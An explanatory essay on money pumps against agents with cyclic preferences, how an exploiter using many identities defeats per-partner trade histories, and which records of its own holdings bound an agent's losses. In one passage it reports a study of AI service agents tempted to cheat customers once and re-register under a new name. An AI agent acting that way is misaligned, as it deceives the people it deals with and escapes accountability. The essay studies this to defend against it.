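# Money pumps split across many counterparty identities, and what an agent must remember to stop them

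## Background: preference cycles, money pumps and partners with several names

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with an item it held earlier but less money. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. It is vulnerable if it has a preference cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, because whichever item it holds, it would pay to swap it for another. Philosophers have mostly used money pumps to argue that such preferences are irrational. Money pumps are also a practical hazard for an agent that trades often and cannot be sure who it is trading with. An exploiter who trades under several names makes the pump harder to spot, because no name has to appear in more than one trade.

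### Preference cycles

A cycle can have any number of items from three upwards. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, defines it as a finite sequence in which the agent strictly prefers each item to the one before and also strictly prefers the first item to the last. With "≺" for "is less preferred than", that is

x₁ ≺ x₂ ≺ … ≺ xₙ ≺ x₁.

An agent can have a preference cycle without being confused. Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and takes the smaller amount whenever the taste is the same. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

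Cycles also come from weighing several criteria at once. Rabinowicz describes an agent that compares a hundred options on a hundred criteria and, of any two options, prefers the one that wins on more criteria. He arranges the rankings so that ninety-nine criteria favour each step from one option to the next, and ninety-nine also favour the step from the last option back to the first. Nearly all the criteria support each preference in the cycle, so checking any one of them alone would reveal nothing wrong. *Back to Blackwell* (2026), a paper on training language models from preferences, reports that such models also often show cyclic preferences when they rank a set of options.

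### The professor and the dean

The best-known money pump comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which credits the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In the example, Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000 (A), an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B because the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in salary, and B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because he thinks the $1,000 difference between them is enough to outweigh rank.

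Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the story with a corrupt dean. The professor already has an offer of contract A. The dean hints that C might be available, and the professor pays him $20 to swap A for C. He pays another $20 to swap C for B, which brings more prestige for slightly less pay, and a third $20 to swap B back for A. The professor now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer. He still prefers C to A, so the dean can start again.

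In the 1955 version, each payment is $25, and the story ends as the department head proposes the third swap. Gustafsson doubts that its authors meant to show a man paying for something he could have kept. Their stated argument was instead that a rational choice picks an option that no other option beats, and that Mr. S. has no such option. The reading in which he loses money became standard later, and the term "money pump" dates from a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

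Rabinowicz holds that an exploiter can pump an agent with cyclic preferences, even one that looks ahead, but he doubts that this vulnerability alone proves the preferences irrational. An owner who wants to stop the losses can act on the first claim without deciding whether the preferences are irrational.

The exploiter also needs only one payment, not three. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, a later paper on the same example, drops the other two as superfluous. In the first two trades, or legs, of the pump, the exploiter can give the agent C for A and then B for C at no charge, and ask for money only on the third leg, which returns the agent to A. An agent that watches for a run of small payments would miss this kind of pump.

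### Why the agent pays, and why it misses the circle

The small sum that the agent pays on a leg is the fee. One might hope to escape the whole problem by preferring never to pay for a swap. Gustafsson blocks this with a principle about what strict preference involves. If an agent strictly prefers X to Y, it prefers X by some margin, so there is a slightly worse version of X, with a little less money attached, that it still prefers to Y. Writing X⁻ for the worse version and "≻" for "is preferred to":

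if X ≻ Y, then for some X⁻, X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y.

An agent that would not give up any amount at all to have X rather than Y can hardly be said to prefer it.

The margin might be worth less than one cent, the smallest amount the exploiter can charge. Gustafsson therefore has the exploiter charge the cent only with some probability, so that the agent accepts a lottery between X and X⁻. The exploiter then collects only some of the time but still risks nothing. The margin also limits how fast the agent can lose money, at least if it takes offers one at a time. No leg can cost more than the preference behind it is worth to the agent, so a large loss takes many legs.

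The professor's other weakness is that he chooses myopically, judging each trade as if it were his last. C is better than A by more than $20, so he takes it without considering what the dean will offer next. An agent that looked ahead, or that stuck to a plan, could escape the standard pump. But looking ahead requires some idea of which offers are coming, and in an open market the exploiter may know this while the agent does not. Myopic choice is then less a failure of intelligence than a normal result of dealing with offers as they arrive.

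Money pump arguments assume that only the options still open should bear on an agent's choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on a web forum, interprets this as assuming that agents have no memory, and objects that this is very restrictive. Whether or not the objection holds philosophically, a real trading agent can keep records, and its owner has to decide which ones.

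### An agent with $100

A small example makes the choice of records definite. An agent holds item A and $100. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it prefers more money to less, and it will pay up to $1 for any swap to an item it prefers. Its holding is the item it has now together with its money balance, so it starts at (A, $100). An exploiter who charges the full fee on every leg takes it through

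(A, $100) → (C, $99) → (B, $98) → (A, $97).

The agent prefers each holding in this chain to the one before it. It also prefers (A, $100) to (A, $97), because the item is the same and it has more money. The cycle among three items is now a cycle among four holdings, and each lap costs $3. After thirty-three laps the agent has A and $1. It spends the $1 on one more trade and ends with C and no money. If the exploiter charges only for the trade back to A, each lap costs $1 and the money lasts a hundred laps.

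The example assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed. Davidson and colleagues noted that someone who appears to choose in a circle may have changed his mind along the way, and that they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if they learned that he had. An agent whose owner tries B for a month and then wants A back has gained something for the fees it paid, but its trades may look identical to those of an agent with fixed, cyclic preferences. A defence that refuses to complete a circle will therefore sometimes refuse a trade that a change of mind justifies.

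### Remembering partners

A counterparty, or partner, is whoever the agent sees on the other side of a trade. The agent usually sees an identity, which may be a name, an account or a cryptographic key. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper on computer networks, describes an identity as something that persists from one communication to the next, and distinguishes it from the entity that presents it. One entity may present several identities. In a Sybil attack, one party uses several identities to pose as many parties. Douceur proved that this is always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic conditions.

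The natural defence against a money pump is a per-partner history, a separate record of the agent's past trades with each identity. Before accepting an offer, the agent checks whether the trade, added to its earlier trades with the same partner, would return it to an item it had before, but with less money. If so, it refuses.

Philosophers proposed something similar well before anyone had to program it. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, recounts Frederic Schick's suggestion that Mr. S., having paid twice, may catch on and refuse further business with the department head. Levy also quotes David Lewis on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all. Lewis remarked of the bookmaker who offers them that "if ever you see one coming, you can refuse to do business with him". He made the point in passing, since he thought the underlying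 inconsistency irrational whether or not anyone exploited it. It is sound practical advice, provided the agent can recognize the bookmaker before dealing with him.

An agent can use its trading history to stop a money pump run by a partner with one name. Suppose the agent starts with A and $100, then pays the partner $1 to swap A for C and another $1 to swap C for B. The partner now offers A for B and $1. The agent's history shows that it began with this partner at (A, $100), and the offer would put it at (A, $97), so it declines. It keeps B and $98, having paid $2 for two swaps it wanted without buying back its own item. The drawback of the rule is that the agent is left with B even though it prefers A.

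All of this depends on the partner keeping the same name. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens to such memories when a new name is free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the full history of the identity they face. If names are fixed, and no more than half of the players leave in any period, a simple rule sustains complete cooperation: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last time, and defect against anyone who broke it. If players can rename themselves freely, the rule fails, because a player can defect, collect 2 and take a new name, and the rule then requires the next partner to cooperate with them as a newcomer.

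Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study a similar temptation for AI agents that sell services. Such an agent can protect its reputation to win future business, or cheat once and start again under a new name. Cheating costs it the future income attached to the old name, plus whatever it takes to re-establish itself. When those costs are small relative to the gain from cheating, reputation no longer keeps the agent honest.

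New identities appear to be easy to create. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals, the people for whom the agents act. That is nearly ninety agents for each person. The figures do not show that these people were deceiving anyone or running money pumps.

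A partner-based memory is worse at stopping a money pump whose legs are spread over several identities than either of these models would suggest. Friedman and Resnick's defector and the cheating seller in Gatta and colleagues both do something wrong under one name and then drop it. In a split money pump, there may be no wrong to record. Each identity makes one trade, at a price the agent was willing to pay, so its history shows one satisfactory trade. Sharing complaints about bad partners would not help, because no single trade gives grounds for complaint. The exploiter also loses nothing by using each name once, as long as the agent offers identities it has never dealt with the same terms as those it has.

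The loss is still easy to see from the agent's own holdings. It started with A and $100, and after three trades it has A and $97, whoever its partners were. The question is whether remembering partners can protect an agent at all when partners can easily take new names, or whether the agent must track its own holdings instead.

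## Tracing a split money pump trade by trade

How well a per-partner history protects an agent depends on the rule the agent applies to it. A simple rule is to refuse any item the agent has earlier handed to the same partner. The essay *Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016) defends stopping as soon as one notices the exploitation, and this rule makes noticing mechanical, because the agent looks up the partner's name and checks which items it has already handed to that partner.

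The rule doesn't take money into account, so it is stricter than a rule that compares balances. An agent following it would refuse to take A back even if a partner offered to pay it $5 to do so.

### One partner, then three

The agent again starts with A and $100 and pays up to $1 for any swap it likes. The exploiter first uses a single identity, Pat.

| Pat's offer | Items Pat has already had from the agent | Agent's answer | Holding afterwards |
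|---|---|---|---|
| C for A and $1 | none | accepts | (C, $99) |
| B for C and $1 | A | accepts | (B, $98) |
| A for B and $1 | A, C | refuses | (B, $98) |

The agent has lost $2 and holds B. Pat can do nothing more, because the agent does not want C in place of B and will not take A from Pat.

Now the exploiter opens two more accounts, Quinn and Ray, and gives each account one job. Pat always swaps C for A, Quinn always swaps B for C, and Ray always swaps A for B. The first lap takes the agent to (A, $97). Then Pat returns and offers C for A again. The agent has handed Pat an A but never a C, so it accepts. Quinn and Ray pass the same check, on this lap and on every later one. After thirty-three laps the agent has these ledgers:

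| Identity | Agent has handed over | Agent has received | Trades | Fees paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat | A | C | 33 | $33 |
| Quinn | C | B | 33 | $33 |
| Ray | B | A | 33 | $33 |

The agent never refused a trade. It has paid $99 and holds A and $1, exactly as an agent with no memory would. Each ledger looks like the account of a regular supplier with a steady price. Someone reading Pat's ledger might wonder where the agent keeps getting another A to hand over. The answer is in Ray's ledger, but the agent never reads the two together.

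The exploiter needs one B and one C to start. It passes the A that Pat receives to Ray, who sells it back to the agent two trades later. After each lap, the exploiter again has one B and one C, plus $3. The web essay *Money pumping* calls this a strong money pump, one that returns both sides to the same assets, so the exploiter can repeat it until the agent runs out of cash or changes its preferences.

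### How many names the pump needs

A longer cycle does not need many more identities. The legs form a ring, with the last leg next to the first, and the item the agent receives on one leg is the item it hands over on the next. An identity that makes two neighbouring legs therefore has the same item on both sides of its ledger, and the rule blocks it by the second lap at the latest. The exploiter can avoid this just by giving neighbouring legs to different identities, because then no item appears on both sides of any ledger and the rule never blocks anyone.

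Two permanent identities are enough for any cycle with an even number of legs, because they can alternate indefinitely. In a four-item pump, Pat makes legs one and three, and Quinn makes legs two and four. Rabinowicz's cycle of a hundred options would also need only two identities. A cycle with an odd number of legs needs three. Alternation would give Pat both the first leg and the last, which are adjacent when the cycle repeats, so Ray has to take one of them.

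An exploiter with too few names can still take some money from the agent before the rule stops it. Suppose it runs the three-item cycle with only Pat and Quinn. On the first lap, Pat makes the first leg and Quinn makes the other two. On the second lap, Pat makes the first two legs and Quinn makes the last. By then the agent has handed C to both of them, so neither can sell it C, and the pump stops. Two laps is the most that two names can manage, however they share the legs. The agent has lost $6, compared with $2 when Pat worked alone.

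### A cap on what each partner can take

The agent could also use a loss cap per partner, refusing any trade that would bring its total fees to one identity above F dollars, regardless of the items traded. With F = $10, Pat, Quinn and Ray each collect $1 a lap and all reach the cap after ten laps. The agent then has A and $70.

The exploiter can no longer keep using the same three accounts. To go on, it needs fresh identities, and three of them can take another $30. In general N identities can take up to

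N × F

dollars, as long as the agent has that much. Nine names working in three teams of three take $90. Without the cap, the loss grew with the number of laps. With it, the loss can grow only as fast as the exploiter adds names. That is a real improvement if names are expensive, since a name that costs more than F to create cannot pay for itself. If names are free, the cap adds only the trouble of opening accounts.

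Lowering the cap F does not solve the problem. At F = $1, the exploiter needs ninety-nine names for thirty-three laps, which a program that can open accounts by itself can easily supply, while the agent can pay each honest supplier only once. Below $1, the exploiter charges F on every leg, each time under a new name. A lap then costs the agent 3F, so the loss falls to zero only when F is zero and the agent cannot pay anyone.

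### Why free names cancel the memory

The same weakness affects every defence that looks only at the partner's history, however much detail the agent records. Let h be the agent's holding, o an offer, and H the agent's full history with the identity making the offer. Suppose the agent's answer depends on nothing else, and write it as

f(h, o, H).

A fresh identity has an empty history, written ∅. Now imagine a second agent that has no memory and treats everyone as the original agent treats a stranger:

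g(h, o) = f(h, o, ∅).

An exploiter that makes every offer under a new name can take anything from the original agent that it could take from the agent without memory.

The two agents start with the same holding. Suppose they both still hold h when the exploiter makes offer o to each. The original agent sees a new name, so its history with that name is empty and its answer is f(h, o, ∅). By definition this is g(h, o), the other agent's answer. Both therefore accept or both refuse, and their holdings still match. The same argument applies to every later offer, so the agents make the same trades and lose the same money. This is true even if the exploiter chooses each offer based on earlier answers, because both agents give it the same answers. If the agents sometimes decide at random, they give each answer with the same probability.

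Better records on each partner don't help the agent if the exploiter uses a new name for each leg. The agent could keep a transcript of every conversation, or use a program trained to detect fraud in a partner's past trades, but a new name has no history to examine. The exploiter may take even more by keeping an old name that the agent has come to trust, so the amount it takes by using new names is the least it can expect.

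The proof relies on several assumptions, and a defence can work by making any one of them false. One is that the agent uses only its current holding and its history with this partner. A best-balance record, which notes the most money the agent has had while holding each item, would break this assumption. Another is that names are free and unlimited. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot tell when two names belong to the same trader, as it might if both used the same bank account.

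The agent without memory loses $99 only if it gives strangers the same terms as established partners. The proof still applies to an agent that gives strangers worse terms, but the comparison is then with an agent that gives everyone those terms, and the exploiter may get much less from fresh names.

Friedman and Resnick found that a good deal of cooperation can survive even when new names are free, if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Suppose our agent pays a stranger at most 20 cents for a swap, and pays the full $1 only after ten trades with the same partner. An exploiter that uses a new name for every leg now gets 60 cents a lap instead of $3. But if it goes back to trading as Pat, Quinn and Ray, each name takes 20 cents a lap for ten laps, $6 in all, and then $1 a lap for thirty-one more. The agent still ends with A and $1, after forty-one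 laps instead of thirty-three.

Poor terms for newcomers therefore work only if something also stops the exploiter from keeping its established names indefinitely. A cap on the agent's losses to each name can do this. If a new partner must first give up d dollars to the agent, and can then collect at most F dollars in fees, each name earns the exploiter at most F − d. When d is at least F, the pump makes no profit. An honest partner might still trade on those terms if it wanted the agent's item enough, but others would go elsewhere. Friedman and Resnick see this as an inherent social cost of letting people choose whether their reputation follows them.

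### The same loss without an exploiter

Pat, Quinn and Ray do not need to have the same owner. Suppose Pat is a collector who has a C and wants an A, Quinn has a B and wants a C, and Ray has an A and wants a B. None of them knows the others. Each offers the agent an honest swap and accepts the $1 the agent is willing to pay. After the three swaps, the agent has an A again and $97, and its ledgers are identical to those from the first lap of the split pump. If the three are dealers, they can restock through ordinary wholesale trade and repeat the swaps.

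The three vendors have no common owner, so a defence that looks for one would find nothing, and reporting them for fraud would be unjust. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* contributes to a philosophical dispute that includes whether the agent should turn away a harmless vendor because of its earlier trades.

Ownership does affect the price, because independent dealers can undercut one another. If Pat asks $1 for a swap that costs her nothing, a rival can ask 90 cents, and Pat can drop to 80. If this happens on every leg, the fees fall towards the dealers' costs. The agent still trades in a circle, but it loses very little money.

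### Whether competition removes the fee

Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment, which is what she owned at the start. This holds even if her preferences change over time and she has false beliefs about how she will behave later. A monopolist, however, could exploit some of these consumers.

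Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, works through an example. A consumer has 3 units of a good for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Writing c₁, c₂ and c₃ for what she consumes on the three days, she judges plans today by

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃).

Today she gives the two later days equal weight, so she would like to even out her consumption across them. Tomorrow she will judge by ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, which gives the last day half the weight of the second day. She does not foresee this change.

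A trader who faces no competition offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units over three days in exchange for her 3, 2 and 1. By her standard on the first day, this is just as good, so she accepts. The next day the trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the two remaining amounts of 1.46. By her new standard this is also just as good, so she accepts. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less on every day than she had at first. With competing traders, she can exchange units one for one. She moves to 3, 1.5 and 1.5 on the first day and back to 3, 2 and 1 on the second, so she loses nothing.

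A different trader can come on the second day. Laibson models the exploitation as a game between the consumer and "a sequence of monopolist arbitrageurs", each of whom makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Meeting many traders one after another therefore doesn't protect the consumer, who is safe only if several traders compete for the same trade at the same time. In the split pump, Pat, Quinn and Ray each carry out a different leg, so they don't compete with each other, even if they are independent.

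The theorem also has conditions that a trading agent may not meet. Selden and Wei (2015) explain in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* that it assumes consumers know current and future prices and that these prices stay fixed. An exploiter who makes private offers one at a time does not provide such prices. The theorem also assumes that a consumer's total satisfaction is the sum of her satisfaction from each day's consumption. Laibson and Yariv themselves constructed a counterexample in which this fails because what the consumer wants on the second day depends on what she consumed on the first. She can then end up with goods worth less than her endowment even in a competitive market.

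The theorem does not cover preference cycles. Laibson and Yariv's consumers can, at any one moment, give every plan a number and choose the plan with the highest, but no set of numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004) is closer to this case because it does not require coherent preferences. In its model, rational traders compete for profits from consumers who are not rational. Sugden reads the result as suggesting that money pumps are benign overall when there is competition. However, he judges the outcome by the opportunities people have, while an agent's owner may care about the agent's bank balance.

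An agent can still lose money when the traders are independent. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, found that when trading is costly, exploitation is plausible only for people with wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. An agent that treats each trade as its last has such beliefs. If every swap costs 5 cents to process, a lap of three swaps costs the agent 15 cents even when nobody makes a profit.

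Profits can also persist when buyers misjudge what each product is worth to them. According to Laibson's lecture, if their errors follow a normal distribution, going from ten sellers to a thousand cuts the mark-up only by about half, whereas in a standard model of competition it would fall to a hundredth of its earlier level. Sellers can also move the charge to a part of the price that buyers overlook. Laibson cites an experiment by Hossain and Morgan with eighty eBay auctions, in which adding a $3.99 shipping charge raised the seller's average revenue, shipping included, from $7.54 to $10.14. An agent that compares quoted fees but ignores delivery costs could make the same mistake as those buyers.

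People can also be exploited through a market. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies people who buy a lottery if someone they have observed bought it and did well. It shows that traders can exploit such people through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value.

False competition is the more immediate danger for an agent that sees only names. Suppose the exploiter opens ten accounts that all offer C for A, one for $1 and the others for between $1.05 and $1.40. The agent picks the cheapest offer and pays $1, the most it was willing to pay. The exploiter has no reason to make the accounts undercut one another, because the exploiter receives the money whichever account makes the sale. One independent dealer who could make the same swap would do more to lower the price than a hundred quotes from the exploiter.

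Competition would also have to lower the fees on every leg. Suppose independent dealers bring the fees for swapping A for C and C for B down to zero, but the exploiter owns every account that offers A in exchange for B. The exploiter can still charge $1 for that swap on every lap.

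## Deciding what the agent must record about itself

The agent can control what it records about itself, but not how many dealers compete for its trade or how many accounts each one opens. A record of its own past holdings is enough to stop a split money pump, whoever is on the other side, if the record survives from one trade to the next, the agent can recognize an item it has held before, and the items keep their value. The agent doesn't need a record if it ranks its options consistently or if its partners' names are expensive enough to replace.

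### The current holding

Every trading agent knows its current holdings, but an agent with a preference cycle needs to know more to stop a money pump, because each trade in the pump is acceptable given those holdings. For example, if it has B and $98 and someone offers A in exchange for B and $1, it accepts because it prefers A to B by at least $1.

To refuse, the agent would have to tell this situation apart from a harmless one. Suppose another agent has the same preferences, began with B and $98, and has never owned an A. Paying $1 for A is a good trade for that agent. Both agents have the same holding and get the same offer, so a rule based only on the holding and the offer must give both the same answer. Either it lets the exploited agent complete the circle, or it stops the other from buying the item it prefers. The agents differ in their past, since only the exploited one held A and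 $100 two trades ago.

If an agent records its past holdings, its past trades can affect what it accepts now. The web discussion *A confusion about preference orderings* points out that the usual money pump argument assumes they do not. Gustafsson would reply that money already paid is a sunk cost. That objection is about whether it is rational to refuse a trade because of earlier ones, but refusing saves the agent money whether or not it is rational.

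### The starting holding

The smallest useful record is the item and the amount of money the agent started with. An agent that started with A and $100 refuses any trade that would give it back A with less money. This stops the three-item pump, because the agent refuses the trade that would leave it with A and $97, and keeps B and $98.

The rule fails if the exploiter can run a cycle that leaves out the starting item. Suppose the agent starts with D, which it likes less than A, B or C. The exploiter sells it A for $1, then leads the agent through trades from A to C to B and back to A. The agent never gets D back, so the rule never applies. After thirty-three laps, the agent has A and no money.

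The agent can make better use of the same record by comparing every proposed holding with the starting one. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study this kind of choice, in which the agent must pick something at least as good as a reference option, such as the status quo. The agent that started with D and $100 would still pay $1 for A. The next trade would leave it with C and $98. It would pay at most $1 to have C instead of D, so it judges C and $98 worse than D and $100, and refuses. Its loss cannot exceed the most it would pay to swap D for something else.

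This rule's weakness is that the reference goes out of date. If the agent later earns $50, the exploiter can take all $50, because every holding along the way still compares well with D and $100. Updating the reference after every trade would be worse, because the reference would then be the current holding, and each leg of a pump leaves the agent with something it prefers to what it had just before. An owner could instead update the reference once a month, but the exploiter could then take up to $1 after each update, plus whatever the agent had earned since that update.

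"Stick to the status quo when in doubt" is therefore good advice only for some agents. Mandler's *Economics without Preferences* recommends it as the most obvious protection for people who cannot rank their options, since arbitrary choices could lose them things they do care about, such as wealth. It doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences, which has no doubt about any single trade in the cycle and so accepts every one.

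### The best-balance record

A best-balance record stores, for each item x the agent has held, the highest money balance M(x) it has had while holding x. Under the best-balance rule, the agent refuses any trade into x that would leave it with less than M(x). If the agent has never held x, the record has no entry for x, and the agent decides by its preferences as usual.

| Offer | Holding if the agent accepts | Best balance with that item so far | Answer |
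|---|---|---|---|
| C for A and $1 | (C, $99) | none | accepts |
| B for C and $1 | (B, $98) | none | accepts |
| A for B and $1 | (A, $97) | $100 | refuses |

The loss stops at $2, as it did when Pat traded under one name. The agent ignores the partner's name, so the exploiter gains nothing by opening more accounts. The rule also stops the circle of trades when Pat, Quinn and Ray are honest dealers who have never met.

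The agent can still get A back if the terms are good enough. If a partner offered A and $2 for B, the agent would accept and again hold A and $100.

A best-balance record can also help an agent that looks ahead. In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, the agent has A and knows every offer in advance. The exploiter first asks for a small payment to leave it with A. If the agent declines, it can swap A for B, and if it declines that too, it can swap A for C. The agent reasons backwards. At the last step it would take C over A, so at the middle step it would take B over C. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A with slightly less money. The agent prefers A even with less money, so it makes the payment. With a best-balance record, it would decline because it has already had A with more money. It would then take B at no charge and still have $100. Gustafsson also describes a version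 in which the first payment is over $1,000,000, which the agent would refuse for the same reason.

### Why the loss has a limit

Let n be the number of different items the agent could hold, and let f be the most that any one trade can take from its balance. Suppose the agent starts with m₀ dollars and has held k different items so far, including the first. Under the best-balance rule, its balance is always at least

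m₀ − (k − 1)f.

This is true at the start, when k is 1. Suppose it has been true up to now, and the agent makes another trade. If the new item is one it has never held, k goes up by one and the balance falls by at most f, so the statement is still true. If the agent has held the item before, the rule ensures that its balance is at least what it was at some earlier time when it held that item. The statement was true then, when k was no larger, so it is true now.

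The agent can never hold more than n different items, so its total loss is at most

(n − 1)f.

With three items and a $1 fee, the limit is $2, which is what the agent loses in the example. The proof doesn't depend on who the partners are, so it holds for any number of them, whether or not they work together.

The limit also holds if partners sometimes pay the agent. Suppose an agent starts with A and $100, and ranks A above B and B above C, with no cycle among the items. It accepts 40 cents to move from A to B and another 40 cents to move from B to C, but will pay $1 to swap C for A. Without a record, it returns to A with $99.80 and can repeat the trades. With a record, it refuses the last trade and keeps C and $100.80. The limit also applies from any moment onwards, so an exploiter that gives the agent $50 to win its trust can win back at most (n − 1)f of that money.

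If the fee is a gamble, as in Gustafsson's pump where the exploiter charges a cent only some of the time, the agent has to apply the rule to the worst balance it might end up with. Otherwise, bad luck could repeatedly leave it back at A with less money.

The record needs one number for each item the agent has held, however many trades it makes. The agent must save those numbers when it shuts down. If a restart wipes them, the exploiter can take another (n − 1)f.

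An agent can save memory by tracking only some items, as long as it tracks at least one from every preference cycle and never takes money to move to an item it likes less. The untracked items then contain no cycle, so the agent can make only a limited number of trades among them before it stops or reaches a tracked item. Its total loss is still limited, but can be larger than if it tracked every item. Suppose the agent tracks only A and starts with C and $100. It pays $1 per trade to move to B, A, C and B again, then refuses to take A back. It has $96 left and has lost $4, whereas with a full record it would have lost only $2.

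For some preferences, this saves only about half the memory. In Rabinowicz's example, a hundred options are arranged in a ring, and most of the hundred criteria favour each option over each of the forty-nine behind it. Three options spaced evenly around the ring therefore form a cycle. To contain no cycle, the untracked options must all lie within half the ring, which has room for fifty-one of them, so the agent has to track at least forty-nine.

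### Why the rule compares an item only with itself

The web essay *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a similar rule for agents that lack some preferences. Under this rule, an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the essay's example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, even if someone adds a dollar to one of them. Without the rule, it might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. The rule makes it refuse the second swap, because it has already turned down keeping both the egg and the dollar.

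This rule is broader than the best-balance rule because it compares each option with everything the agent has turned down, including different items. The essay proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, but the proof assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming and that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z).

With cyclic preferences, the broader rule can leave the agent with no permitted choice. Suppose the agent gives up A and $100 for C and $99. If someone then offers it B in exchange for C and $1, it must refuse, because it prefers the A and $100 it turned down to B and $98. Next, someone offers it A in exchange for C and $1. It cannot keep C, because it prefers the B and $98 it has just refused, and it cannot take A with $98, because it once turned down A with $100. The best-balance rule avoids this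 problem because it never forbids the agent to keep what it has. However, the agent sometimes has to act against a preference, as when it keeps B despite preferring A.

### A running total of losses

The agent could instead record only one number, the total fees it has paid to all partners, and stop when that total reaches a cap. With a cap of $10, the exploiter gets $10, whatever items and names it uses.

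Useful trades also count toward the cap. After ten swaps that its owner wanted, the agent has to stop trading, and hostile partners could use up the cap on purpose. If the owner resets the cap every day, the agent can keep trading, but the exploiter can take $3,650 a year.

The agent also needs a definition of a loss. If it buys a printer for $40, its balance falls by $40, but it has lost nothing if the printer is worth $40. The fee in a swap is easy to see, but a seller can hide a fee in the price of a purchase, so the agent has to know roughly what the printer is worth before it can add anything to its total.

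The table gives the agent's loss under each record. The agent starts with $100 and pays $1 a leg to an exploiter that can use as many names as it likes. In the last column, the agent starts with A, and the exploiter also renames the goods on every lap.

| Record | What the agent keeps | Agent starts with A | Agent starts with D | Goods get new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current holding | nothing from the past | $100 | $100 | $100 |
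| Starting holding, refusing only a return to it with less money | one item and one balance | $2 | $100 | $100 |
| Starting holding, refusing anything worse than it | one item and one balance | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Best balance | a balance for each item held | $2 | $3 | $100 |
| Running total, capped at $10 | one number | $10 | $10 | $10 |

An agent that refuses anything worse than its starting holding loses the least here, but only because it earns nothing after it starts. The best-balance record also protects later earnings, as long as the agent recognizes the goods.

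### Goods the owner uses up

The best-balance rule treats goods as if they lasted forever. Suppose an agent with $100 buys its owner a coffee for $3, and the owner drinks it. Buying a second coffee would leave the agent with a coffee and $94. Because it had $97 the last time it held a coffee, it refuses, and it never buys another at that price.

The agent can fix this by lowering every entry in the record by $3 once the owner has drunk the coffee. Likewise, if the owner tries B for a month and then wants A back, the agent lowers every entry by what the month's use of B was worth, and can then pay that much to return to A. The owner should be the one to report what has been used, since a seller could make false claims about use to get the agent to lower its entries.

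### Prices that really move

Suppose an agent with A and $100 sells A for $50, so it has $150. If the market price of A then rises to $60, buying it back would leave the agent with A and only $90, so the rule would make it refuse a fair trade. If the price instead falls to $40, the rule would let the agent pay up to $50, and a seller could overcharge it by $10.

The agent can correct both mistakes by adjusting the entry for A as the price changes. When the price rises by $10, it lowers the entry from $100 to $90. When the price falls by $10, it raises the entry to $110, and a seller who asks $50 for A gets nothing.

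An agent that uses prices to adjust its record is vulnerable if its trading partners can move those prices. Elm Wealth's *Extrapolators Beware the Money Pump* (2026), a note from an investment firm, describes a Mr. X who expects price movements to continue. Two traders, Ping and Pong, exploit this. After one round, the share price is back where it began, but Mr. X's $200 portfolio has lost $1.15. After a thousand rounds, the traders have 99.7% of his money. The agent should therefore use prices from a market too large for its partners to move. It can also compare its total wealth at times when the price was the same, which would have revealed Mr. X's loss after one round.

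### Bundles that never exactly repeat

If an agent can hold several goods at once, each combination counts as an item. Twenty goods, each either held or not, make 1,048,576 combinations. With a $1 fee, the limit on losses is $1,048,575, which does not protect an agent that has only $100.

Goods that come in any quantity are harder still. Suppose A is a kilogram of flour, and after one lap the exploiter returns 999 grams. The record has no entry for 999 grams, so the agent accepts. The agent could prevent this by refusing any holding that has less of some good than an earlier holding and no more of any other. But the exploiter could then return 1,001 grams. The agent would gain a gram of flour and lose $3, and to recognize this as a bad deal it would have to put a value on a gram of flour.

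Economists have the same problem when they look for money pumps in shopping records, because shoppers may never buy the same basket twice. They work from prices and spending instead. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example, which we can read in dollars, of a shopper who buys each of two baskets only once. She spends $11 on the first basket when the second would have cost $8, so the first must have been worth at least $3 more to her. On another day, at different prices, she spends $9 on the second basket when the first would have cost $7, so now the second seems to be worth at least $2 more. Someone who sold her both upgrades could make $5, a quarter of the $20 she spent.

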